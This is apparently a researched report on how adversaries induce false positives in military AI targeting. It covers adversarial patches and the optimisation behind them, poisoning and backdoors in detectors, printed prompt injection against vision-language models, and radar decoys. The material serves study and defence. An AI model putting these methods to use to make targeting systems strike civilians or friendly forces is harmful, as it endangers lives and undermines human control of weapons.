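# Attacks that make military AI see civilians, friendly forces or empty ground as targets

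## What is an induced false positive, and why would an adversary want one?

Automatic target recognition uses software to find military objects, such as tanks, rocket launchers or warships, in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Armed forces have worked on it since the Cold War because their sensors gather far more imagery than people can look through. Today's systems use machine learning. Engineers show a model many labelled pictures, and the model learns whatever patterns go with each label. Such a system can miss a tank that is there or mistake a tractor for a tank.

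Most research on deceiving AI targeting systems concerns concealment, which makes a system miss a real target. In an induced false positive, an adversary deliberately causes the system to report a target where there is none. The system may mistake a bus, a patch of empty ground, or one of its own army's tanks for a target. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2024) calls the side that uses the targeting system the deployer and the side that tries to deceive it the adversary. These neutral terms are useful because it is not always obvious which side is attacking in this kind of deception.

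### From sensor to strike

A drone's camera (the sensor) might record a farmer's flatbed truck parked beside a road with irrigation pipes on its back. A detector, which is a trained model that marks objects in sensor data, draws a box around the truck, labels it "rocket launcher" and attaches a confidence score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score reflects how well the image fits the patterns the model learned for launchers, and without further checking it shouldn't be read as a 62% chance that a launcher is there. The software then compares the score with a threshold that people chose in advance. If the score is too low, the box never appears and the truck is safe. If the score passes, someone may nominate the truck, which means putting it on a list of possible targets. A reviewer looks at the picture and any other intelligence, and a commander picks a weapon and orders the strike.

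In the United States, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System puts most of these steps on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how computer-vision models label potential targets with yellow boxes in live drone or satellite video. Users validate the labels, select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, give the order and watch the effects. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, a pace that leaves users little time to catch a false label.

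A software detection can lead quickly to a strike. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm labourers died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. Shabibi alleges a mistake, not enemy deception.

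In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, finds "limited doctrine" for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in military operations. Targeting also requires more specific labels than analysis does. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a strike decision can depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian-made models.

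### Two errors and one threshold

A false negative is a failure to report a target that is there. Radar engineers call a false positive a false alarm and a false negative a missed detection. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) defines the false-alarm probability as the chance that the system reports a target given that none is present, and the probability of missed detection as the chance that it reports nothing given that a target is present.

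The threshold links the two. Suppose the drone's camera covers four real launchers and six harmless objects. The detector scores the launchers at 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the harmless objects at 0.80, 0.62 (the farmer's truck), 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | False positives (of 6 harmless objects) | False negatives (of 4 launchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
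| 0.90 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging the truck also makes the detector miss two launchers. No threshold avoids both errors, because the truck scores higher than those two launchers. Only a detector that better separates harmless objects from real targets can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Jon Reifschneider (2026) found the same trade-off in *When appearance and motion disagree*, which tested alarms for detecting explosive boats among ordinary harbour traffic by adding simulated attack runs to recorded vessel tracks. One alarm sounds when a boat that the camera has classed as recreational approaches the protected site faster than a set speed. With the cutoff at 10.9 knots, the alarm caught 95.1% of simulated 20-knot attacks but also sounded for 10.4% of innocent recreational approaches. Raising the cutoff to 14.1 knots reduced false alarms to 8.8% and detections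 to 90.3%.

An adversary who can induce false positives disrupts this tradeoff. If the adversary adds an eleventh object, a harmless one built so that the detector scores it at 0.97, it passes every threshold in the table. The deployer cannot exclude it without also losing all four launchers. A cruder fake that scores only 0.60 will still pass if the deployer has lowered the threshold to 0.50 to find well-hidden launchers. Hiding real launchers well therefore makes it easier for fake ones to pass.

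### Decoys, adversarial inputs and poisoned data

The oldest means is the decoy, a physical or electronic imitation of a real target, such as an inflatable tank or a transmitter that copies the signal of an air-defence radar. A decoy works because it shares the features by which anyone would recognise the real target, so it may deceive people as well as machines, and its maker doesn't need to know anything about the deployer's model. Imitation can also be used for concealment. Reifschneider recounts that Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage for attacks on shipping, and that some of their attack boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew.

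An adversarial input exploits the model instead. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed an object that any person would call a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled it "rifle" with around 90% certainty, even when they turned it round or upside down. The researchers had computed a surface pattern that the model associated with rifles. David Danks, then head of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, said in IEEE Spectrum that no ordinary deception would lead a human intelligence officer to mistake a turtle for a rifle.

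The turtle is weaker evidence about targeting systems than its fame suggests, because it fooled a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a detector must first find the object. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) cites earlier work that found detectors harder to attack. It requires a false-positive attack to make the detector find at least one object of the chosen class when none is present.

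An enemy will also seldom have a copy of the deployer's model. An attack designed with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and one designed without it is called a black-box attack. Black-box attacks often rely on what Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls transferability, the tendency of an input that confuses one model to confuse another. Transferred attacks succeed less often. In Reifschneider's digital tests, patches on a boat's hull hid it from the camera model in 18 to 23% of white-box attempts, but in only 5 to 8% when the attacked model had an unfamiliar design. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images, so the drop is more reliable than the exact figures.

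Poisoning reaches the detector earlier, through its training data. An adversary adds doctored pictures to it, and if these pair a chosen mark with a chosen label, they can create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until the mark appears. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried this in *AutoDetect* (2025), using 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels in them to "military truck". With 20% of the pictures poisoned, the patch produced the false label in at most 10% of attempts. With 40% poisoned, the best result was 52%, but the model's accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which its owner would probably notice. The poisoned models also labelled many unmarked objects as military trucks, so even the 52% may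 overstate the patch's effect.

### What the adversary hopes to gain

Kwik sorts these deceptions by purpose. A military false positive directs the system against the deployer's own forces. Alhajjar gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous weapon that misidentifies friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. Kwik adds a less direct hypothetical, in which adversarial inputs distort a remote operator's view of the battlefield until the operator approves a strike on the deployer's own compound.

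An adversary induces a civilian false positive to draw fire onto civilians, because their deaths help the adversary. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) gives a fictional example based on the MIT turtle. A vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines on market day, and the occupier's automatic sentry guns classify them as rifles and kill dozens of villagers. The occupier loses local support, and the outcry forces it to retire every gun, though the guns had worked well until then. The weaker side in such a war needs no advanced weapons, only a printer and a capable technical team.

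With an agnostic false positive, the adversary wants the shot to go somewhere else and does not care where. A banner that makes an AI system classify a building as a military objective would be enough, whether the building is an empty barn or a block of flats. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to protect the real targets rather than to get homes bombed. The deception worked on people, long before AI target detectors existed.

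Kwik uses "random drop" for the least ambitious aim, making the system less accurate. Smoke that blinds a laser-guided bomb does this, since the bomb may still hit its target or may land in a field or a village. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports a similar effect on a machine-learning detector for radar images. A single type of patch lowered the detector's confidence in some images, produced numerous false alarms in others and made real objects vanish in the rest. An adversary cannot plan a battle around such mixed results but may not need to, because a commander who sees a system fail unpredictably may stop trusting it and take it out of service.

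In this classification, "positive" refers to targets, not to detections in general. Suppose an adversary makes a surveillance system report dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so the deployer calls off the strike. The system has reported people who do not exist, but Kwik classifies this as a false negative because it protects a real target.

### Why a chosen error is harder than any error

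A targeted attack must make the model give one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For each wrong label *j*, let *d(j)* be the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the model give that label. An untargeted attack needs a change only as large as the minimum of *d(j)* over all the wrong labels. An adversary who needs the label "tank" must make a change of at least *d*(tank), which can never be less than that minimum and is usually more.

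Experiments support this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that aiming for a chosen class changes how much distortion an attack needs, and that the size of the change depends on the class. It also found that targeted attacks become easier as images get larger, so high-resolution sensors don't protect against them. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reported that targeted attacks on traffic-sign recognition were harder than untargeted ones. Reifschneider's hull patches hid a boat in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 attempts they never made the camera model relabel a hostile boat as a fishing or pleasure craft. Those patches were meant to make a dangerous thing look harmless, so the result shows how hard it is to get a chosen label but provides little evidence of how often a harmless thing can be made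 to look dangerous.

Inducing a false positive is difficult but possible. Earlier targeted attacks on detectors changed the label of an object already in the picture. In *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) found a way to make detectors "fabricate" objects of a chosen class whether or not the picture contained any. They worked with everyday photographs and driving scenes, not military imagery.

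Kwik accordingly ranks military and civilian false positives as more demanding than agnostic ones. An agnostic adversary doesn't mind whether the misidentified object is a tree or a bus, but the detector must still label it a target with enough confidence to pass the threshold. Only random drop leaves both the object and the label to chance.

### Inducing compared with hiding

The computer science paper *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calls the two directions the hiding attack and the appearing attack. An army that wants to hide can repaint its own tanks, take its time testing the result, and succeed if the AI labels them as anything other than tanks. An army that wants to create a false target must get a decoy or pattern to the place where the target should appear. This is fairly easy on its own ground, and Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that commanders most want to send robotic systems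 into contested areas, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. Getting patterned objects into civilians' hands is harder, and the army usually can't reach its opponent's vehicles, which may be why Kwik's example of tanks firing on friendly tanks relies on poisoning.

The two attacks also harm different people. When an adversary successfully hides a tank from the AI, the deployer's troops meet it without warning. A successful false target makes the deployer waste a munition and some time, and the strike can also hit villagers or friendly soldiers if the location isn't an empty field.

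Hiding can go unnoticed until the hidden force acts, because it leaves no report to question (although a boat hidden from the camera may still show on radar). A false target, by contrast, appears on a screen, where a reviewer can check the image, and if nobody stops the strike, there will be wreckage to examine. A poisoned system that fired on friendly forces at every opportunity would soon be discovered, so Kwik expects that an adversary would need a trigger to control when it does so.

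It takes longer to find out why a strike went wrong than to find out that it did. The adversary can remove a pattern soon after it has worked, and the deployer is likely to be the only party with the records to reconstruct what happened. In the story of the turtles, the investigation takes weeks, and by then the guns are gone. This delay helps an adversary who wanted a civilian false positive, because the public learns of the deaths the same day but learns of the trick late or never.

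## How can a printed pattern make a detector report something that is not there?

The pattern on the MIT turtle came from a calculation much like the one that trains a model. Engineers train a model by adjusting it until its answers for a fixed set of pictures match the correct labels. An adversary uses a similar calculation to adjust the picture instead, leaving the model unchanged, until the model gives the label the adversary wants.

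### Computing the pattern

Suppose an adversary wants a detector to report a laptop on an empty table. The adversary pastes a square of random colours into a photograph of the table and runs the detector, which gives the square a "laptop" score of 0.02. The loss measures how far this output is from the wanted one. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score, which is 3.9 here and would be zero for a score of 1. With a copy of the model, the adversary can calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value in the square would reduce the loss. The adversary shifts all the values slightly to reduce it and runs the detector again. After a few hundred rounds, the score may have climbed to 0.95, with a loss of 0.05.

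Researchers have not agreed on why this works so well, according to a survey of 94 attacks by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). One explanation in the survey is that small changes add up. A square of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 colour values, and changing each one slightly in the direction that favours "laptop" can greatly raise the score for that label.

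A pattern computed from a single photograph usually fails in the next one, because the camera has moved, the light has changed or the printer has altered the colours. To prevent this, Expectation over Transformation averages the loss over many random changes of angle, size, position and light. For example, one candidate square might score 0.95 from the front but only 0.01 from the side and 0.01 in shade, while another scores 0.40 in all three cases. The average loss is 3.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the method selects the second, which passes a threshold of 0.30 in every case.

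*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole procedure in one line. The researchers work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

p̂ = arg minₚ E [ L( f_θ( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ], with x ∼ X and t ∼ T

- *x* is a background photograph, drawn at random from a collection *X*.
- *p* is the patch, a grid of *h* by *w* pixels with three colour values each.
- *t* is one random combination of position, size and rotation, drawn from a range *T* that the adversary sets in advance. The expression *t(x, p)* stands for the photograph with the patch pasted in that way.
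- *f* is the detector, and *θ* stands for its learned parameters, which stay fixed throughout.
- *y′* is the chosen wrong label, and *L* is the loss, which shrinks as the detector's output approaches that label.
- *E* is the average over all the backgrounds and transformations.
- "arg min" picks out the patch that makes this average smallest, and *p̂* is that finished patch.

Because the backgrounds vary too, the finished patch does not depend on one particular scene. To account for printing, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, penalise both colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also found that adding artificial weather to the averaging did not necessarily improve their patches and sometimes made them worse.

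### From the turtle to detectors

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and made the turtle to demonstrate it. They photographed the turtle 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else incorrect in 16 and a turtle in 2. They also printed a baseball with a pattern meant to be classified as "espresso", which worked in 59 of 100 photographs. They had picked both labels at random, so the result did not depend on any likeness between turtles and rifles. The more viewpoints and lighting conditions a pattern had to work under, the more strongly it had to alter the object's surface.

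Both objects fooled a classifier, but early attempts to fool detectors in the same way failed. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still found stop signs that had fooled a classifier. The original attack had relied on someone cropping the picture to the sign first, whereas a detector draws its own box, a little differently each time.

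The number of boxes a detector checks also makes it harder to produce a false detection. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of YOLO that divides a picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, or 1,805 in all. For each box, YOLO estimates the chance that it holds any object and the chance of each class. It keeps the box only if the object score multiplied by the highest class score passes a threshold. A pattern that scores 0.9 for "stop sign" but only 0.05 for "there is an object here" gets a product of 0.045, so the detector does not report it. Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless reported preliminary success with what they called a creation attack, in which stickers made a detector report stop signs that did not exist.

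Faster R-CNN starts from even more candidates, about 20,000 regions per picture. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted in a patch that Google researchers had designed to make classifiers output "toaster", but Faster R-CNN still recognised everything else in the scene. Their own patch, DPatch, attacked the box and the label together. They optimised it with the "correct" output set to a single object of the chosen class, located exactly where the patch was. In the examples they show, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of a picture made Faster R-CNN report a television there with a score of at least 0.997, and nothing else.

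DPatch showed that detectors could be attacked, but it is weaker evidence that a patch can create false targets than that it can hide real objects. Liu and colleagues measured success mainly by the fall in the detector's average precision, an accuracy score for the real objects in the pictures, which dropped from 75.1% to about 1%. With a patch designed to produce a false "bike", the detector soon gave that label but placed the box inaccurately. An adversary who wants to draw a weapon to a particular spot needs both the label and the position to be right. The attack also existed only as pixels in a file, as the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) points out. Other researchers later adapted it to work in front of a camera.

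### A thousand photographs of printed patches

MITRE's experiment tested false-positive patches in ordinary surroundings. The team made 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten object classes and three detectors. The classes were apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday things. The team optimised each patch for 500 rounds, with random COCO pictures as backgrounds, and printed it ten inches across on matte card.

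Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer took three patches to at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, and varied the distance and angle. They brought back 1,011 photographs, between 10 and 42 of each patch. For comparison, the team digitally pasted every patch into 15 COCO pictures.

Braunegg and colleagues counted a false detection only if its confidence exceeded 0.30 and its box overlapped the patch. They ignored boxes more than twice the patch's size, because a bench under the patch could have caused them. The percentages below are shares of photographs, not of patches, so 17% means that the chosen label appeared in 17% of the photographs.

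| Patch made for | Detector tested | Chosen label, digital | Chosen label, printed | Any wrong label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 43% |
| Faster R-CNN | SSD | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37% | 5% | 34% |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8% | 14% | 39% |
| SSD | SSD | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| SSD | RetinaNet | 7% | 4% | 30% |
| RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | 14% | 1% | 33% |
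| RetinaNet | SSD | 1% | 0% | 15% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 29% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the chosen label appeared in 23 to 50% of the digital pictures but in only 3 to 17% of the photographs. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, printed patches produced the chosen label 0 to 14% of the time. Some wrong label appeared in 15 to 43% of the photographs.

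Patches did not always work best on the model they were made for. Those made for SSD produced their chosen label more often on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD itself (6%), while patches made for other models never produced their chosen label on SSD. Some detectors are easier to fool than others, so an adversary who doesn't have the deployer's model may still succeed if the deployer happened to choose a vulnerable one.

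Much of the fall from 50% to 17% probably comes from the patch's smaller size in the photographs rather than from printing. In the digital tests the patch filled between 5 and 25% of the picture. In the photographs it typically filled about 2%, and in 947 of the 1,011 it filled less than 10%. For patches below 10%, the digital rates with full knowledge of the model drop to 7% for Faster R-CNN, 3% for SSD and 5% for RetinaNet. The printed rates are 15%, 1% and 1%, so print did better on one detector and slightly worse on two. Only 11 photographs showed a Faster R-CNN patch that filled a tenth of the picture or more. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in all of them, but that is too few photographs for a reliable rate. Still, a patch that fails in a wide view might work when the camera zooms in, or when software cuts a large aerial image into small tiles before searching it.

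The patches made for Faster R-CNN also worked less often at steeper viewing angles. They made that detector report the chosen label in 21% of the photographs taken almost head-on, 16% of those taken at a moderate angle and none of the nine taken at a steep angle. The team had not included the distortion caused by a slanted view in the optimisation.

The figures for "any wrong label" need more caution, because some of these errors may have come from the patches' bright colours and simple outlines rather than the computed pattern. The detector often labelled round patches as kites, umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions, handbags or books. Every photograph contained an optimised patch, so there was no plain coloured card for comparison. A label such as "kite" would also be useless to an adversary who needs the detector to report a rocket launcher.

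### Finding the patches

Robust patterns tend to be conspicuous, so the deployer can look for them. Braunegg and colleagues tested several ways of flagging their own patches. In the most successful one, they pasted newly made patches into ordinary COCO pictures and trained a detector to find both the patches and the normal objects. At the looser of two standards for placing the box, it found 98.1% of the patches in the test photographs, with an average precision (which also accounts for false alarms) of 94.3%. A version trained to find patches alone found only 88.5%, with an average precision of 73.9%, apparently because it had not learned what normal objects look like.

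The control experiment suggests that a defender could find patches nearly as well by searching for brightly coloured, busy shapes. The team trained another detector on squares and circles of random noise, which had no adversarial effect, and it found 97.9% of the real patches with a precision of 93.6%. This approach works only while adversaries use such shapes, and the detector's own false alarms were mostly colourful, textured objects. Braunegg and colleagues expect that an adversary could evade detection by making patches closer to natural colours, or by optimising them against the patch-finder as well.

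Other defences needed no examples of patches. One randomly switched off parts of the detector and repeated the classification to see whether the label changed. False labels changed more often than correct ones, and the method separated the two well among 4,428 detections, 273 of which came from patches. Another defence trained a model to compress and rebuild small squares of ordinary pictures, then flagged the squares it rebuilt badly. It flagged patches, but also leaves and other fine natural textures, which would be a serious nuisance for a drone searching a wood for hidden vehicles.

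### From photographs to moving cameras

APRICOT assessed each photograph separately, but a vehicle or drone records video, and its software determines how to treat a detection that lasts only a moment. The best evidence on this comes from cars that recognise traffic signs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks meant to hide signs from four popular car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack succeeded. The researchers found that this was probably because three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed the spot, even after the team had taken the sign away for a minute. An attack needs to work only once to make such a car report a false sign, but it must work throughout the approach to hide a real one.

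Let *x* be the chance that an attack works on one stretch of road, and let *m* be the number of stretches. The attack hides a real sign on every stretch with probability xᵐ, and creates a false sign on at least one stretch with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If *x* is 0.5 and there are five stretches, it hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. These figures assume the stretches are independent. In practice they share the same light and printed pattern, so a pattern that fails on the first stretch is more likely to fail on the next, and the true gap between the two rates is probably smaller.

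Wang and colleagues made printed signs using the methods of *Seeing isn't Believing*, measured them outdoors, and applied their formulas to the results. The false signs reached a calculated success rate of 87.6% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and averaged 64.2% on six other models. The hiding attack reached 45.1% with full knowledge and averaged 12.4% on the other models. These figures are estimates for research models, and the tests on actual cars covered only the hiding attack.

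A targeting system would favour the adversary, as the cars do, if its software kept every momentary detection on a list until somebody cleared it. Software that required the same label in most of the frames over several seconds would reverse that advantage, but it would also react more slowly to real targets.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that a car's software recognizes as a sign but a person does not. The paper shows examples fooling the sign recognition in commercial cars from leading brands. In a survey, 21% of people took the DiffSign images for real stop signs. An older method that left the word "STOP" in the picture fooled 68% of people, so it worked more as an ordinary fake than as an adversarial input. APRICOT's patches were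 abstract and gaudy, and some contained fragments that looked like the target, such as apple shapes. Image generators can now produce false objects that look like things a person might expect to see by the roadside.

### Aerial, infrared and radar images

Research on military-style imagery has moved more slowly towards false targets, and most of it still aims to hide objects. Woo and Lee printed patches for cars seen from above and tested them outdoors against a detector they had full access to. One design was a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and another used strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around the car. In simulation, the strips worked best and cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof patch did better because the camera could see it more consistently, so an attacker relying on the simulation would have chosen the less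 effective design.

The optimisation could in principle raise that confidence over bare ground instead of lowering it over a car, but Woo and Lee did not attempt this. Success at one would not guarantee success at the other, because a false target has to supply all the evidence of a car, while a hiding patch only has to disturb evidence that already exists. Weather may also affect the two differently. In Reifschneider's tests with patterned boats, severe glare and spray raised the share of missed boats by up to 22 percentage points. Conditions that blur a real boat would probably blur a false one too.

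In several studies, false detections appear only as a by-product. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) used an attack that raises the detector's overall error, so both missed and invented objects count as success. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) treats false ships as a flaw to remove and attributes them to excessive random changes to the background during optimisation, not to the patch itself. *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks detectors for aerial and satellite images without access to their inner workings, still describes balancing effectiveness with physical feasibility as a main challenge for the field.

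Thermal infrared cameras register the heat objects give off, so printed colours have little effect on them. The adversary has to shape the heat instead, for example by cutting heat-blocking material into a computed outline. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, used this method to hide people from a detector in over 88% of attempts at distances beyond 25 metres. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes earlier physical infrared attacks as mostly suppressing heat or altering it in small areas, and proposes a patch that adapts to its surroundings. These methods show that an adversary can control a thermal image quite precisely, but not that anyone has used this control to create a convincing vehicle where there is none.

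Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. One recent attack on a detector that reads these pictures produced many false targets. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* tested its patch on satellite-style pictures of ships, with full knowledge of the detector. False alarms rose from about one in every 23 pictures to just over one per picture, and the share of real ships that the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%. The attack weakened the echoes from real ships whose positions the researchers already knew, so it doesn't show that an adversary could make a detector report a ship on empty sea. The researchers made the changes to finished images. They proposed electronic jamming as a way to produce the same changes in reality, but didn't test it.

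Physical patterns for radar must use objects that reflect radio waves. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes how research has moved from altering radar images directly to simulating metal corner reflectors placed around a vehicle. That work also aims to keep recognition software from identifying a real vehicle.

### Models that describe pictures in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in sentences. It is attractive for searching imagery because it can report objects outside any fixed list of classes. An adversary can attack it through its vision encoder, which converts the picture into numbers, or through its ability to read.

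*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes an attack on the encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. The attack alters one picture, almost invisibly, until the encoder turns it into nearly the same numbers as a second picture. The language part of the model then describes the second picture. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance. The researchers needed full access only to the encoder, which makes up 1.6% to 18% of each model, and developers publish many encoders openly. Two of the three researchers work for the French defence company Thales.

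They tried 1,000 random pairs of pictures on four open models. The gap between how often the models made the chosen error and how often they made any error was even wider than in APRICOT. The weakest model gave the chosen description in 41 to 47% of cases and the strongest in only about 2%, but all four gave a wrong description in at least 93% of cases. The method accepts any pair of pictures, so it could also be used to make a model describe an ambulance as a tank, but they didn't report results for such pairs separately. The changes were also digital. Faintly altering every pixel requires access to the image file, which an adversary with only a printer and a camouflage net does not have.

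*GHOST* (2025) studies false positives directly by generating natural-looking pictures that make a model report an object they do not contain. In its strictest test, the researchers discarded every picture in which any of four ordinary detectors found the object. The vision-language model still reported the object in 22.7% of the 1,419 pictures that remained. The detectors disagreed with the model in every one of these false reports, so a deployer who ran both on the same picture would have had a warning. As in the Thales work, the test used computer images, not objects placed in front of a camera.

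The simplest method is to use printed words. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on objects in a scene, and these changed the model's answers when it read them. The attacker needed no access to the model and did not have to query it beforehand. The highest success rate across ten models, in simulation and in real surroundings, was 98%. The tasks were answering questions, planning and navigation rather than finding military targets. The attack needs neither a copy of the model nor an optimised pattern, the two requirements that made APRICOT's patches difficult to use. It does not work on a conventional detector, which assigns labels but cannot follow written instructions.

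### Fielded military systems

No public test shows how often a printed pattern makes a fielded military system report a false target. APRICOT's photographs date from 2019, and the experiment used household objects, phone cameras and detectors published between 2015 and 2017. Later experiments used newer models and other sensors. However, the experiments on overhead, infrared and radar images mostly measured how well patterns hid real objects, and the experiments on false objects used road signs or everyday photographs. Liezenga and colleagues, who work on military detectors, call for large military datasets with physical patches in operational settings, but acknowledge that these would be slow and difficult to make.

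The missing tests could come out either way. The highest success rates come from attacks made with full knowledge of the model, which an adversary would not have if the model were secret and trained on a military's own imagery. But secrecy is not reliable protection, and published success rates are a poor guide to how a particular product will behave. Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks on commercial cars. One attack had fooled unfamiliar models in only 18.9% of its original tests, yet a version of it hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

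## How are false targets created in radar, lidar and identification signals?

Printed patterns work on sensors that form a picture from light. Radar and lidar instead send out pulses and measure the echoes, and identification systems send a coded signal and wait for a reply. An adversary who alters the echo or the reply can create a false target without a printed pattern. Many of these attacks deceive the sensor itself. The false signal physically reaches the receiver, so it would mislead a human operator as well as a machine. Others deceive only the learned model that interprets the data, as the MIT turtle did.

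### Reflectors that make small objects look large

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. Radio waves cover 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the echo returns after 100 microseconds, the pulse has made a 30 km round trip and the object is 15 km away. The strength of the echo depends partly on the object's radar cross-section, a measure, in square metres, of how large the object appears to the radar. Shape and material can make this area far larger or smaller than the object's physical size.

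A Luneburg lens is a ball, usually of layered plastic, that bends radio waves so that those arriving from one side meet at a point on the far side. A metal cap there reflects them back through the ball towards the radar. A flat metal disc of the same width can return an equally strong echo, but only when it faces the radar squarely, whereas the lens works over a wide range of angles. The cross-section of an ideal lens is

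σ = 4π³a⁴ / λ²

where *a* is the radius of the ball and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a lens 20 cm across has a cross-section of about 14 square metres, comparable with a fighter aircraft that has no stealth design. A plain metal ball of the same size has a cross-section of about 0.03 square metres.

The power returned to the radar is proportional to σ/R⁴, where *R* is the distance, so a radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of σ. A radar that detects the metal ball at 20 km would detect the lens at about 92 km. Stealth aircraft carry such reflectors in peacetime so that air traffic controllers can see them, and Russia fits Luneburg lenses to cheap decoy drones. The lens imitates only the strength of an aircraft's echo. It also stops working at long wavelengths, so a radar with a wavelength of two metres would receive almost nothing from a 20 cm lens.

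### Replayed echoes and the ADM-160

An active decoy records the radar's pulse and transmits a copy, which the receiver processes as an echo because it has the same waveform. If the decoy waits 10 microseconds before transmitting, the false object appears 1.5 km farther away than the decoy. A copy sent in response to a pulse always arrives too late to make the object appear nearer than the decoy. To make it appear nearer, the decoy must predict the next pulse and transmit early, which is possible if the radar repeats a regular pattern.

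The US ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy is a small jet-powered missile that imitates larger aircraft. *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026) describes how US forces can send it ahead of a raid so that the defender's radars show more fighters or bombers than are coming. The first version flew in 1999, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, is now restarting production. The design of the decoy's electronics is secret, so Griessel explains them using a Boeing patent on the same kind of technology, but Northrop Grumman makes the actual system, which may differ.

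The device in the patent alters the captured pulse in three ways:

- It splits the pulse into copies with slightly different delays, because a real aircraft reflects radar along its whole length. The echoes from the nose and tail of a 15-metre aircraft arrive 0.1 microseconds apart, about five times the spread that a three-metre decoy could produce by itself.
- It adds the flicker that spinning engine blades give to an echo, matched to a jet engine of a particular size.
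- It keeps varying the signal's strength and polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates), much as a real aircraft's echo changes in flight.

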